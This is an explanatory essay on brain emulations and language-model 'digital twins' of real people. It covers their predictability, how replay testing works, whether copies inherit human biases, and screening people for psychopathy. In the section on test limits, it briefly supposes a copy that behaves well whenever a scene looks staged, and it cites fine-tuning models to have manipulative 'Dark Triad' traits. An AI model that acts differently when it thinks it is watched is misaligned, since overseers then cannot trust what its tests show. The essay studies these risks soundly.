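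In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment in awake mice. They used light to add a few spikes to a single neuron and watched 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours were firing more. The effect was brief, but while it lasted, software could identify about 60% of the time which of up to ten neurons the researchers had stimulated.

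None of these studies shows that an extra spike changes what an animal does, and some brain activity is very precise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice as the mice touched things with their whiskers. The neurons' responses to a touch varied less than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) suggests how both results can be right. It cites a whisker experiment in which the first spike after a touch carried 83% of the information and each later spike carried much less. A strong outside signal may briefly force the network to respond reliably before its own unstable activity takes over.

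If the same holds for people, the woman's copy would hear an insult in much the same way every time, but what it did a few seconds later would be harder to predict. London and colleagues think the brain copes with its own sensitivity by relying mainly on how often neurons fire and much less on exactly when. That would help with learning what a copy is like in general, but not much with predicting what it will do on a particular afternoon.

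### No general test for bad conduct

No general method can prove from the code whether a copy will ever do something terrible, because a result that goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s rules out any method that works for every program. Suppose an auditing program could always determine correctly whether any other program would ever take a bribe. Someone could then write a program that runs the audit on itself, takes a bribe if the audit clears it, and never takes one otherwise. The audit would be wrong about this program whichever verdict it gave, so no such audit can exist.

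The theorem does not rule out proving that the woman's copy is safe in some particular way, because it depends on a program built to defeat the audit, and her copy would not be one. Engineers often prove useful facts about particular programs, for example that one never divides by zero. A larger obstacle is that such a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must not do. "Never divide by zero" is easy to express in terms of stored numbers, but nobody knows how to express "never take a bribe" in terms of billions of simulated neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan makes this worse, because it lets a laboratory build a copy without understanding how the brain produces such behaviour.

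Watching a program from outside may not reveal its rule, even if the program is short. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He said he would defy anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a new number. People are not designed to be that obscure, though, and their friends can predict a good deal of what they do.

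The laboratory could predict the copy's behavior by running a duplicate ahead of it, which is impossible with a person. At 1,000 times human speed, the duplicate would live through the next hour in under four seconds. The staff would learn exactly what the copy was about to do, provided they could give the duplicate everything that would reach the copy during that hour, including whatever its visitors were going to say. A copy working alone on a fixed set of documents could therefore be nearly as predictable as a calculator, but if it spent the hour with the woman's sister, the staff could predict its behavior only as well as they could predict hers.

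### Does noise make the copy someone else?

Brains also contain noise, or random variation, some of it from chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that so few molecules can be involved in switching on a gene or operating a synapse that chance decides the outcome. They accept that noise, like chaos, will prevent any copy from matching its original moment by moment. But they think a meaningful emulation is still possible, because the brain itself thinks despite the noise.

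Sandberg and Bostrom propose adding noise to the model. The noise could come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that uses arithmetic to produce numbers that look random but follow entirely from a starting number, called the seed. The sequence eventually repeats, but one widely used generator produces about 10⁶⁰⁰¹ numbers before it does. If that were not good enough, engineers could attach a physical source of randomness to the computer, though Sandberg and Bostrom rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs true randomness.

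An emulation with the right connections might generate much of the brain's apparent randomness without added noise. According to *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns*, single cortical neurons respond very reliably when researchers stimulate them directly in a dish, so most of the variation in a living brain comes from network activity. The model in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* shows how this can happen. Its output neurons follow fixed rules, yet their firing looks random and their spike times vary from trial to trial, even while no noise enters from outside.

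In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores argues that brain noise may be too irregular for a copy to reproduce accurately. He cites evidence that it is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called such variation "wild". In his account, extreme events occur far more often than they would under a bell curve, and a single unusual event can keep having effects at unpredictable times. Shores concludes that a copy might come to differ greatly from its original, and that an attempt to copy a particular person could produce an entirely different one.

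Wild noise is easier to simulate than Shores suggests. A one-line program can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate 1/u. The result will exceed a thousand about once in a thousand tries and a million about once in a million, and such numbers have no finite average. Programs can also generate 1/f noise, which doesn't have to include extreme events. A brain's firing can't have the infinite variance that Shores attributes to wild randomness, because a brain has a limited number of neurons and each can fire only so fast.

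The mouse recordings partly support him. Ribeiro and colleagues found that bursts of activity varied enormously in size and length, and that big ones were much more common than a bell curve would predict. But the researchers built a digital network of 90,000 simple units that responded to small disturbances much as the mouse cortex had. Such noise is harder to measure than to produce, because a short recording may contain none of the rare large events.

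Shores illustrates his point about identity with a slot machine. If an engineer copies one so exactly that the copy always gives the same results as the original, anyone who has the copy can predict the original, which then no longer works as a slot machine. If the copy gives its own unpredictable results, it works as a slot machine but doesn't match the original. Shores thinks copying a brain presents the same choice.

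For a slot machine, the second copy is clearly better because it pays out at the same rate. The same standard seems right for the woman. Chance affects her future too. If a few molecules had moved differently last Tuesday, she might have had a different week, but nobody would say she was a different person. Noise has affected her brain all her life, and her friends still recognise her temper after twenty years. If the copy has the same kind of noise, they should recognise its temper too.

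Chance sometimes changes a life, though. One of two copies started from the same state might happen to make a friend who steadies it, and the other might not. After ten years, their characters could be noticeably different. Shores leaves open whether either would still be the same person as the woman. Her past is evidence of how her copies will tend to behave, and so of how dangerous they might be to other people, but that evidence gets weaker as their lives diverge.

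### The case for analogue hardware

Shores also doubts that a digital computer is the right kind of machine. Digital quantities change in steps, but much in the brain varies continuously, including the interval between two spikes and the strength of a synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the steps don't matter once they are smaller than the brain's noise. As a rough check, suppose a neuron's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts. A 16-bit number divides that range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. The background noise in recordings from brain tissue is tens of microvolts, so the steps would be much smaller than the noise.

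Shores accepts that noise limits the precision of analogue machines, but his "argument for noise" treats it as an advantage. Errors let neurons try out new connections, and he cites research from 1991 in which analogue noise helped neural networks learn more effectively than digital noise did. He argues that an emulation needs analogue hardware because continuous noise offers an infinite range of alternatives.

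The first half of this argument is plausible. Noise helps some systems learn, and a model that left it out could be less adaptable than its original. But digital machines can use noise in the same way. Noise would even preserve the small changes to a synapse that a computer loses by rounding to the nearest stored value. If an experience should strengthen a synapse by three tenths of the step between stored values, and the computer rounds up at random 30% of the time and down otherwise, a thousand such experiences will strengthen it by about 300 steps, which is the correct total.

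The second half of the argument is weak because the brain could benefit from infinitely fine differences only if it could tell them apart, and the next burst of noise wipes out any difference much smaller than itself. The 1991 result may show that one kind of noise worked better than another in particular networks, but it can't rule out that some digital noise would be good enough.

If Shores were right, the safety case for software would be much weaker, because an analogue copy would be nearly as hard to test as the woman herself. Nobody can save an analogue machine's state exactly, because every measurement is slightly off, or repeat a run exactly, because the noise is different each time.

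### A thousand runs from one saved state

Running as software lets people study a copy in ways that no psychologist can study a person, though it doesn't make the copy wise or calm. Suppose researchers at the laboratory want to know how the woman's copy reacts when a colleague blames it for someone else's mistake. They could try this only once with the woman herself, because she would remember it the next time. With the copy, they can save its state, play the scene and note what happens, then restore the saved state and repeat the test, and the copy won't remember the earlier run.

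If the model includes pseudorandom noise, the staff can give each run a different seed. Suppose they do 1,000 runs and the copy shouts in 120. They can be fairly confident that, from this state and in this scene, it shouts between 10% and 14% of the time. They could then do another 1,000 runs that start out the same except that the simulated body is short of food. If the copy now shouts in 310, hunger makes it more likely to shout. They should compare the totals rather than individual pairs of runs, because in a chaotic system any change soon makes two runs with the same seed differ as much as two runs with different seeds.

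The missing-spike experiment on the simulated visual cortex used the same method on a small scale. London and colleagues also simulated networks in which they could add spikes and detect the results. The code is in the online archive ModelDB. The same approach could help test treatments.

Exact replay also makes it practical to keep a complete record. If the laboratory saves the state at the start of the day, the seed, and everything that reached the copy through its senses, it can reproduce the rest. Saving the whole state once a second would take far more storage. At one byte for each of roughly 100 trillion synapses, each state takes 100 terabytes, which adds up to more than eight million terabytes a day. After an outburst, investigators could go back to the minute before it and inspect any part of the model, though they would still have to work out what they were looking at.

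However, exact replay is not automatic. Computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. In the standard number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A large computer divides its work among thousands of processors, which may finish in a different order each time. In a chaotic model, a difference in the last digit is enough to change the rest of the simulated day. Engineers can force the order to stay the same, though this usually slows the computation, and they would have to do so before the outburst they want to investigate.

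### Where the test results stop applying

A thousand runs from one saved state show how the copy tends to behave from that state, but not how it would react to the same accusation after a month of working for someone it despises. The staff can test other states and scenes, but there are too many to cover. If only twenty yes-or-no details of a situation mattered, such as whether the copy was hungry or had an audience, there would be more than a million combinations. Running each one a thousand times for ten minutes would take more than 19,000 subjective years, or 19 calendar years on one machine running at 1,000 times human speed. If the copy can suffer, the tests would also put it through about a billion unpleasant scenes.

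Tests can miss rare behaviour even within a single scene, just as they can miss rare faults. By the same 3/n rule of thumb, 1,000 runs without violence show only that the copy probably becomes violent less than about 0.3% of the time. A copy that dealt with a million people might still attack up to 3,000 of them. If Shores is right that brain noise includes rare, extreme events, the worst behaviour seen in testing would be a poor guide to the worst the copy could do.

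Conversations with other people are also difficult to replay. If the testers change something and the copy answers the sister differently than it did the first time, her recorded reply no longer makes sense. They must then either ask her for new replies, which she can't give a thousand times without being influenced by earlier runs, or replace her with a model that may have faults of its own.

The copy might also suspect a test. It forgets each run, so it can't learn the testers' habits from experience, but it would remember what the woman knew before the scan, including that laboratories test copies. A copy with something to hide could decide to behave well whenever a scene looked staged. The testers could try many versions of the scene and compare the results, though they might never know whether any version had convinced the copy that it was real.

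In his 1947 lecture, Turing considered a related way to check calculations, which was to repeat a job several times and let an "electronic roulette wheel" decide how to round the numbers. The spread of the answers would indicate the size of the error. He thought such estimates "leave much in doubt", used a lot of machine time, and didn't help anyone who found that the errors were intolerably large. Repeated tests of a copy have the last of these weaknesses, since they might show that it shouts at one colleague in eight but not how to stop it.

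Replay would also help people with bad intentions. A thief who stole a saved state could run it, offer it a thousand bribes, restore it after each refusal, and then make the offer that worked to the copy it was saved from. A con artist usually gets only one or two attempts to deceive a person. The laboratory would therefore have to guard the saved states it uses for testing as carefully as the copy itself.

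All these results go out of date if the copy learns. After a year of ordinary work, it will be in a state that nobody has tested, with new friends, new grievances and perhaps better control of its temper. The laboratory can save the new state and repeat its tests, but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the copy ran.

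## Do copies trained on a person's words and answers reproduce that person's failings?

Researchers have already used language models to make behavioural copies of thousands of living people. They have compared the copies with the originals on opinions, personality, reasoning errors and decisions about small sums of money. There is much less evidence on cruelty or mental illness.

### Making a copy from words

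A language model first learns to predict text written by an enormous number of people. Its developer then trains it to be helpful, accurate and polite, a stage called post-training. To copy the woman with the bad temper, a company would interview her or have her fill in a long survey, give the model her answers, and instruct it to answer new questions as she would. It could also fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles her emails or diaries.

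When a model is trained to copy a woman from a two-hour interview, very little of the copy comes from her. The interview produces about 6,500 words, and the model has to fill in whatever she leaves out with what it has learned about people like her. If a colleague insults the copy and it shouts, it may be drawing on something she said about her temper, or only on a stereotype of short-tempered women. If it stays calm, that may be because of its post-training.

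In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, such a copy simulates the woman but doesn't emulate her. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that similar answers from a person and a model can come from quite different processes. A model told that someone is 65, for instance, may also assume that she is retired or in poor health.

If an emulation of the woman lacked her temper, its model of her brain or body would probably be wrong in some way, whereas a behavioural copy could lack it because a company wanted its chatbot to be pleasant. Results from behavioural copies are therefore weak evidence about emulations, but they still matter because companies already sell such copies.

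### Copies of 1,052 interviewed people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking for their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, because people don't always give the same answer twice.

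In the first version of the study, the copies predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers. The current version uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Copies based on interviews matched 69.4%, and copies that also had the person's answers to other survey questions matched 72.8%, about 92% of the participants' own rate.

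The 92% figure overstates how well the copies capture individuals. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question uses no information about any individual, yet it matches 59.3% of answers, which is already 75% of the participants' own rate. The best of these copies get about two thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. Three of the researchers are cofounders of Simile, a company that develops such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before they founded it.

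The interviews did not help the copies predict participants' choices in games about sharing money or trusting a stranger. Copies given both interviews and survey answers were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies given only facts such as age and education were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When the participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

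This suggests that copies may struggle to reproduce a person's failings. An official who would take a bribe is unlikely to say so in an interview, so his copy would have to infer it from what he did say. The games posed a milder version of this problem, and more information about the person didn't solve it.

### Weaker matches in nineteen new studies

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours. They then gave most of each person's answers to a language model to make copies they called digital twins. On questions whose answers were held back, the copies scored 71.7% for accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the people themselves when they answered again and 59.2% for random guessing.

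*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of the same panel, covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The copies' accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.4% for a model given no information about the person and 74.6% for one given only 14 demographic facts. The correlation between the copies' answers and the people's averaged 0.20, so the copies accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people.

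Accuracy and correlation give such different impressions because accuracy in these two studies depends on how far a copy's answer is from the person's, while correlation depends on whether people with higher scores have copies with higher scores. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If both copies answer 3, each is off by one point, and nobody could use them to tell the two people apart. If the copies answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but they put the people in the right order.

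Copies can predict people's behavior with high overall accuracy and still miss a rare failing. Suppose 5 officials in 100 would take a particular bribe. If all 100 copies refuse it, the copies are 95% accurate but wrong about all 5 officials who would take it.

The two research groups also asked about different things. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten, and give some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Many of the outcomes in Peng and colleagues' studies were new and often unrelated to anything the participants had already told the researchers. Even when Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on up to 650 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. That suggests the 500 answers contain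 limited information about how someone will respond to something unfamiliar.

Newer models alone did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 gave the best correlation, 0.23. Better information may help more. In the current version of Park and colleagues' paper, the best copies agreed with their originals on 73% of answers and with a generic model on 64%, whereas Peng and colleagues' copies were closer to a generic model than to the people.

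### Errors that the copies leave out

Toubia and colleagues' held-back questions included 16 classic experiments on biases in judgement. Zhang and Ma later built copies of the same people with six newer or different models. The copies reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 effects found in the people, depending on the model. The table shows some effects that the copies mostly lost or reversed.

| Test | What people did | What their copies did |
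|---|---|---|
| Accept a vaccine that kills 5% to avoid a flu that kills 10% of patients | About 45% refused | 4% refused in Toubia and colleagues' study; 0.2% to 9.4% with five of Zhang and Ma's models |
| Predict a series of random outcomes when one is more likely | About 30% used the best strategy, which is to choose the likelier outcome every time | All used the best strategy |
| Estimate the number of African countries in the UN after seeing a high or low figure | Their estimates moved towards the figure | 98.8% of Toubia and colleagues' copies gave the correct answer, 54 |
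| Judge a doctor's decision to operate after hearing the result | They judged it more kindly if the operation succeeded | Toubia and colleagues' copies approved either way |
| Decide how often to buy from a shop, with or without money already spent | They bought more often if they had already spent money | They bought less often, except with one of Zhang and Ma's models |

Other errors appeared with one model but not another. People take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses than when the same choice is described in terms of gains. Toubia and colleagues' copies, which ran on a version of GPT-4.1, did this too, but none of Zhang and Ma's copies that ran on DeepSeek models did. Both sets of copies used the same people's answers, so whether a copy showed this bias depended partly on which company's model it ran on.

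Even when a copy shows the expected human bias, it may have learned it from written descriptions of the bias rather than from the person's data. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected for them. Peng and colleagues' copies showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment designed to produce the same effect. A laboratory that tested a copy only with well-known experiments could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it had inherited a human weakness.

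Simulated people can know too much. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai tried to repeat the "wisdom of crowds" experiment, in which many individual guesses are wrong but their average is close to the truth. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, made the simulated participants unrealistically accurate, which the researchers called a "hyper-accuracy distortion". The copies that correctly counted the African countries have the same problem, although the participants in this experiment were not copies of particular people.

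In a more recent study, *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave people questions that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. One asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people say 27, but a hole contains no dirt. Fewer than 10% of the 473 participants got full marks on the new test. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulate the participants from their profiles. Every simulated participant got full marks, even though the profiles included how prone each person was to such mistakes.

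The same simulated participants did reproduce the people's descriptions of themselves on personality questionnaires, but this was fairly easy because the profile in the prompt already stated the traits. A copy of a careless thinker might therefore say that it hates thinking hard and then solve every puzzle it is given. Likewise, if the woman told an interviewer that she has a terrible temper, her copy might say the same but never lose its temper.

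Some copies do make mistakes. Weatherhead and colleagues gave invented profiles to three other models, and between 49% and 85% of the simulated participants got full marks, depending on the model and the test. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of errors. Most of the simulated participants who fell short of full marks scored 0 or 1 out of 4, whereas most people scored in the middle on the new test. Compared with people, too many of the simulated participants made no errors and too few made a moderate number.

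### Too little variety between people

Copies also differ from one another less than people do. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the copies' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that on the General Social Survey, the answers of copies based on demographic facts had 70% of the spread of people's answers, and that adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%.

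The lost variety matters because dangerous people are often unusual. If a method pulls everyone towards the average, the copy of an exceptionally cruel man will probably be less cruel than he is. But a company that chooses to copy a woman for her exceptional patience may also get a copy less patient than she is.

### Disorder and cruelty in particular people

No published study appears to have copied a particular person's mental disorder or antisocial traits and then checked the copy against that person. Toubia and colleagues included questionnaires on depression and anxiety, but they used the answers to build the copies, so a copy could score correctly by repeating them. Someone could withhold those answers and ask each copy to fill in the depression questionnaire, but even a good match would not prove much. Depression scores in Toubia's sample had a correlation of 0.62 with neuroticism,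 a personality trait, so a copy might predict the score from the person's personality without reproducing how a depressed person thinks or behaves from day to day.

The closest work is *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026), which presents four virtual patients for training therapists, each based on transcripts of four to seven real therapy sessions. The anonymous profiles are meant to make each virtual patient coherent and clinically plausible, but a plausible patient can still be quite unlike the one in the transcripts. Some psychiatrists hope digital twins could predict how an individual patient would respond to treatment, but *Blocking the Reflection*, a review of the idea, describes large obstacles, including the quality of the data.

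Most other studies ask a model to act as a generic patient, which tests how it portrays an illness but not whether it can copy a person who has one. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models in this role with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. The real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients. At the same depression scores, nearly all the simulated patients reported all eight main symptoms, compared with about half of the real people. Models told to act mildly depressed had a median score of 12, above the mild range of 5 to 9.

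Human actors imitated patients better than the models did. In a study of post-traumatic symptoms, students told to fake an injury answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same scores, while no model did so more than 37% as often. When the researchers gave models the symptom profiles of real people, simulated interviews regained half to two thirds of the missing variation. A copy of a depressed person would therefore need that person's own symptoms in its prompt, or it might show several that the person never had.

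Post-training probably makes copies less likely to reproduce a person's antisocial traits. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) asked models to play fictional characters and found that they became less convincing as the characters became less moral. The models had most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. A copy of a charming, manipulative man might therefore be rude and honest, which would make the copy much less dangerous and much easier to spot. Peng and colleagues' copies also tended to give answers that make a person look good.

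Developers can undo this politeness. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes giving models traits associated with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) through a small amount of further training, or fine-tuning. The researchers compared the results with a sample of people but didn't try to copy any individual. Their work suggests that fine-tuning might preserve a person's cruelty that prompting would hide. It could also make the copy cruel in ways the original was not.

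### Failings that copying exaggerates or invents

Park and colleagues' participants also took part in five published experiments, which tested how people judge blame, fairness and harm. The effects were typically 4.9 times as large in the best copies as in the people, partly because the copies varied so little. If a person is slightly harsher towards someone who seems to have caused harm on purpose, that person's copy might be much harsher.

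One of these experiments examined people's willingness to harm others whom they see as less than human. The participants showed no clear effect, and neither did the copies given their interviews. Copies based on demographic facts or short self-descriptions showed an effect in one direction, and copies based on surveys showed one in the opposite direction. The model could more easily invent a reaction when the researchers told it less about a person's life.

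A copy may also pick up the language model's own faults, including ones the original person never had. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases without asking them to copy particular people, and found that the amount of bias depended on the model's size and how specific the prompt was.

Self-descriptions are another source of exaggeration. A depressed woman may tell an interviewer that she is a failure and that her friends only put up with her, and a copy trained on the interview will treat this as information about her. Talking to the copy could then reinforce these beliefs, even if the copy is not itself depressed. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) warns of this risk for people who talk to chatbots made in their own image.

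Imitation can remove a flaw, enlarge it or create a new one, so a company can't assume that a behavioural copy has inherited its original's failings or improved on them. The woman's record is some evidence of what her copy will say about politics or religion, but much weaker evidence of how it will treat a colleague. The copy might also gain or lose a bias if the company moved the same transcript to a different model, even though the woman hadn't changed.

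## Who would be copied, and what happens when a flawed mind is duplicated?

An accurate emulation would be only as trustworthy as the person it copied. Its owner could run it on a million computers, so choosing the wrong person to copy could do far more damage than appointing the wrong person to a job does today. Some writers on AI safety fear that callous and selfish people would be the most eager to upload themselves. A survey published in 2021 tested that fear only indirectly.

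### Who approves of mind uploading?

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, analysed answers from 1,007 English-speaking adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants rated their agreement with 27 statements, such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way", which measured the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They then read a story about a scientist, Henry Willington, who sends tiny machines into his brain. The machines replace his neurons one by one with a simulation, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The participants judged his decision on nine scales, including how moral it was and whether he deserved punishment.

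Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more. The link was weak, and it disappeared when they dropped a different, non-significant link from their statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism. Its link to approval was more robust and remained when the model included all three traits. The main result therefore comes from an exploratory analysis, as the paper acknowledges.

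The effect is also small. Machiavellianism had a correlation of 0.18 with approval, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.15 for psychopathy and close to zero for narcissism. Since the figures for Machiavellianism and psychopathy are so similar, and the two traits correlated at 0.53, the study gives little reason to think that manipulative people would approve of uploading but psychopaths would not. Sensitivity to sexual disgust predicted people's answers better than either trait, with a correlation of −0.32.

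The story may have affected the result. Henry experiments on himself without waiting for the necessary permits, so manipulative participants may have approved of his rule-breaking more than of the technology. The researchers also chose a procedure that leaves only one Henry, to avoid puzzles about multiple identities, so we don't know what participants would have thought of a man who wanted to make many copies of himself.

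Someone can also think Henry did nothing wrong without wanting to upload themselves, and the questions about him didn't cover whether participants would. Real volunteers would have to find a laboratory that wanted them and agree to a procedure that destroys the brain.

Suppose, though, that approval did decide who volunteers, and only the most approving 1% of people came forward. If both traits follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.18 would make the average volunteer about half a standard deviation more Machiavellian than the average person. The most Machiavellian 1% of the population would make up about 3% of the volunteers, which is three times their share of the population but still a small minority.

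Volunteers would have other motives too. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, by Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, cites research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading, while religious people may be less likely to. If the first laboratories accept only people who are dying, illness and money may influence who applies more than personality does.

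### Who would employers choose?

Enthusiasm matters less if someone else pays for the scan and picks the candidates. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, and he calls all the copies of one person a clan. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book *The Age of Em*, he anticipates scans of only a few hundred to perhaps a thousand people, most of them among the most productive on the planet. The book predicts that the first scans would be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones of young people who can learn more easily.

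Hanson expects successful emulations to be about as exceptional as Olympic champions or heads of state, and to be unusually conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. If he is right, employers would filter out many of the flaws people worry about, because agreeable people are seldom callous and emotionally stable people are less prone to depression.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), draws a different conclusion from the same reasoning. If employers can choose a tiny group from all of humanity, he asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. Copies of such people would be unlikely to rebel, but if their employer told them to falsify a safety report, perhaps nobody in the company would refuse. Most employers would consider obedience a strength, and it isn't a mental disorder, but it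 makes a copy as dangerous as whoever gives it orders.

Employers can also only select for traits they can see. A manager who takes credit for other people's work may have an excellent record, and the colleagues who know about it may be afraid to say so.

### How common is psychopathy?

The risk of copying a psychopath by accident depends partly on how common psychopathy is. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. Its overall estimate is 4.5%, but the individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. Studies that used Hare's checklist or its shorter version gave a combined figure of 1.2% (95% confidence interval 0% to 3.7%). Other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4%.

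The most worrying figure for Hanson's scenario is the estimated 12.9% prevalence of psychopathy among people in certain organisations, compared with 1.9% in community samples. It comes from only three studies, with 668 people in total: American managers and executives, Australian purchasing and supply professionals, and the staff of an Australian advertising agency. The studies used three different instruments, and the confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. Sanz-García and colleagues advise caution about this result. It doesn't establish that one executive in eight is a psychopath, but a laboratory that recruited mainly executives shouldn't assume that the community figure applies to them.

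Hare's checklist could miss some callous candidates. He and his colleagues developed it with prisoners, and some of its items concern juvenile delinquency, breaches of parole and the variety of a person's crimes. A callous executive with a clean record may therefore score too low. Sanz-García and colleagues discuss the idea of "successful psychopaths", whose fearlessness, confidence and charm help their careers. Psychopathy also comes in degrees, so a candidate just below the cutoff may be almost as callous as one just above it.

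### Screening the candidates

A laboratory could test candidates before scanning them. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 1% of them have a dangerous trait. The test rejects 90% of the people with the trait (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the people without it (its specificity). Of the 1,000 people with the trait, it rejects 900 and passes 100. Of the other 99,000, it rejects 9,900 and passes 89,100.

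So 89,200 people pass, and about 0.11% of them have the trait, roughly a ninth of the original rate. But of the 10,800 who fail, only 900, or about 8%, have it. A candidate who fails is therefore very probably harmless, and it would be unfair for an employer or insurer to treat the result as a diagnosis.

A laboratory that needs only a few hundred people could set a much stricter cutoff, because it could reject thousands of harmless people and still have enough. If that cutoff excluded 99% of the people with the trait and half of everyone else, only about 0.02% of those who passed would have it.

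The result also depends on how common the trait is among the candidates. If 12.9% of them had it, as in the organisational samples, the first test would pass 1,290 people with the trait and 78,390 without it. People with the trait would make up 1.6% of those who passed, which is worse than choosing at random from a population where the rate is 1%.

The test will also perform worse if candidates lie. Someone who hopes to live for centuries in a computer has a strong reason to seem kind and stable. *Testing personality in student selection* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies in which the same people took personality tests with and without something at stake. They gave themselves moderately better scores when the stakes were high. Warning people that testers have ways to detect faking reduces it by about 30% on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Using Overt and Covert Items in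 Self-Report Personality Tests*, so much of it would remain.

Psychopathy may be especially hard to measure by asking people about themselves. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* summarises the sceptics' view that psychopaths tend to be deceitful, have little insight into themselves, and have good reason to distort their answers when a court or parole board will use them.

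*Biased Symptom Reporting and Antisocial Behaviour in Forensic Samples* reports that half of the people who scored below the cutoff for psychopathy gave answers that made them look highly virtuous, compared with 12% of those who scored above it. People with psychopathic traits may be franker about their unpopular attitudes. Alternatively, some of the low scorers may have been psychopaths who hid it, and a laboratory that had only the questionnaire couldn't tell which.

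In the example with 100,000 applicants, suppose that lying reduces the test's sensitivity from 90% to 45%. Then 550 people with the trait would pass instead of 100, and they would make up about 0.6% of those who passed. A second questionnaire might not help much, because anyone who can fake the first can probably fake the second. Former colleagues and old records are harder to manipulate. A full assessment with Hare's checklist already requires an interview and information from files. This takes a long time, but a laboratory could do it for a few hundred finalists.

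### One original or a hundred?

Suppose that the laboratory scans k people and makes the same number of copies of each. Each original has a chance p of having a certain flaw, independently of the others, and all of that person's copies inherit it. Let X₁ be 1 if the first original has the flaw and 0 otherwise, and so on up to X_k. The share of all copies that have the flaw is

F = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_k)/k.

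Each X has an average of p, so F does too. The expected share of flawed copies is therefore the same for one original as for a hundred. But the spread around that average is different. Each X has a variance of p(1 − p), and because they are independent, the variance of their sum is kp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

Var(F) = p(1 − p)/k.

If p is 1% and there is only one original, there is a 1% chance that every copy has the flaw and a 99% chance that none does. With 100 originals, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. When any do, it is usually only one or two, so the flaw affects 1% or 2% of the copies. The chance that ten or more originals have it is less than one in ten million.

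Which of these is safer depends on the danger. The table gives the chance that the flawed share is large enough to cause a disaster, under different assumptions about how large it must be.

| Share of flawed copies needed for a disaster | Chance with 1 original | Chance with 100 originals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 1% | 26% |
| 3% | 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 1% | Practically zero |

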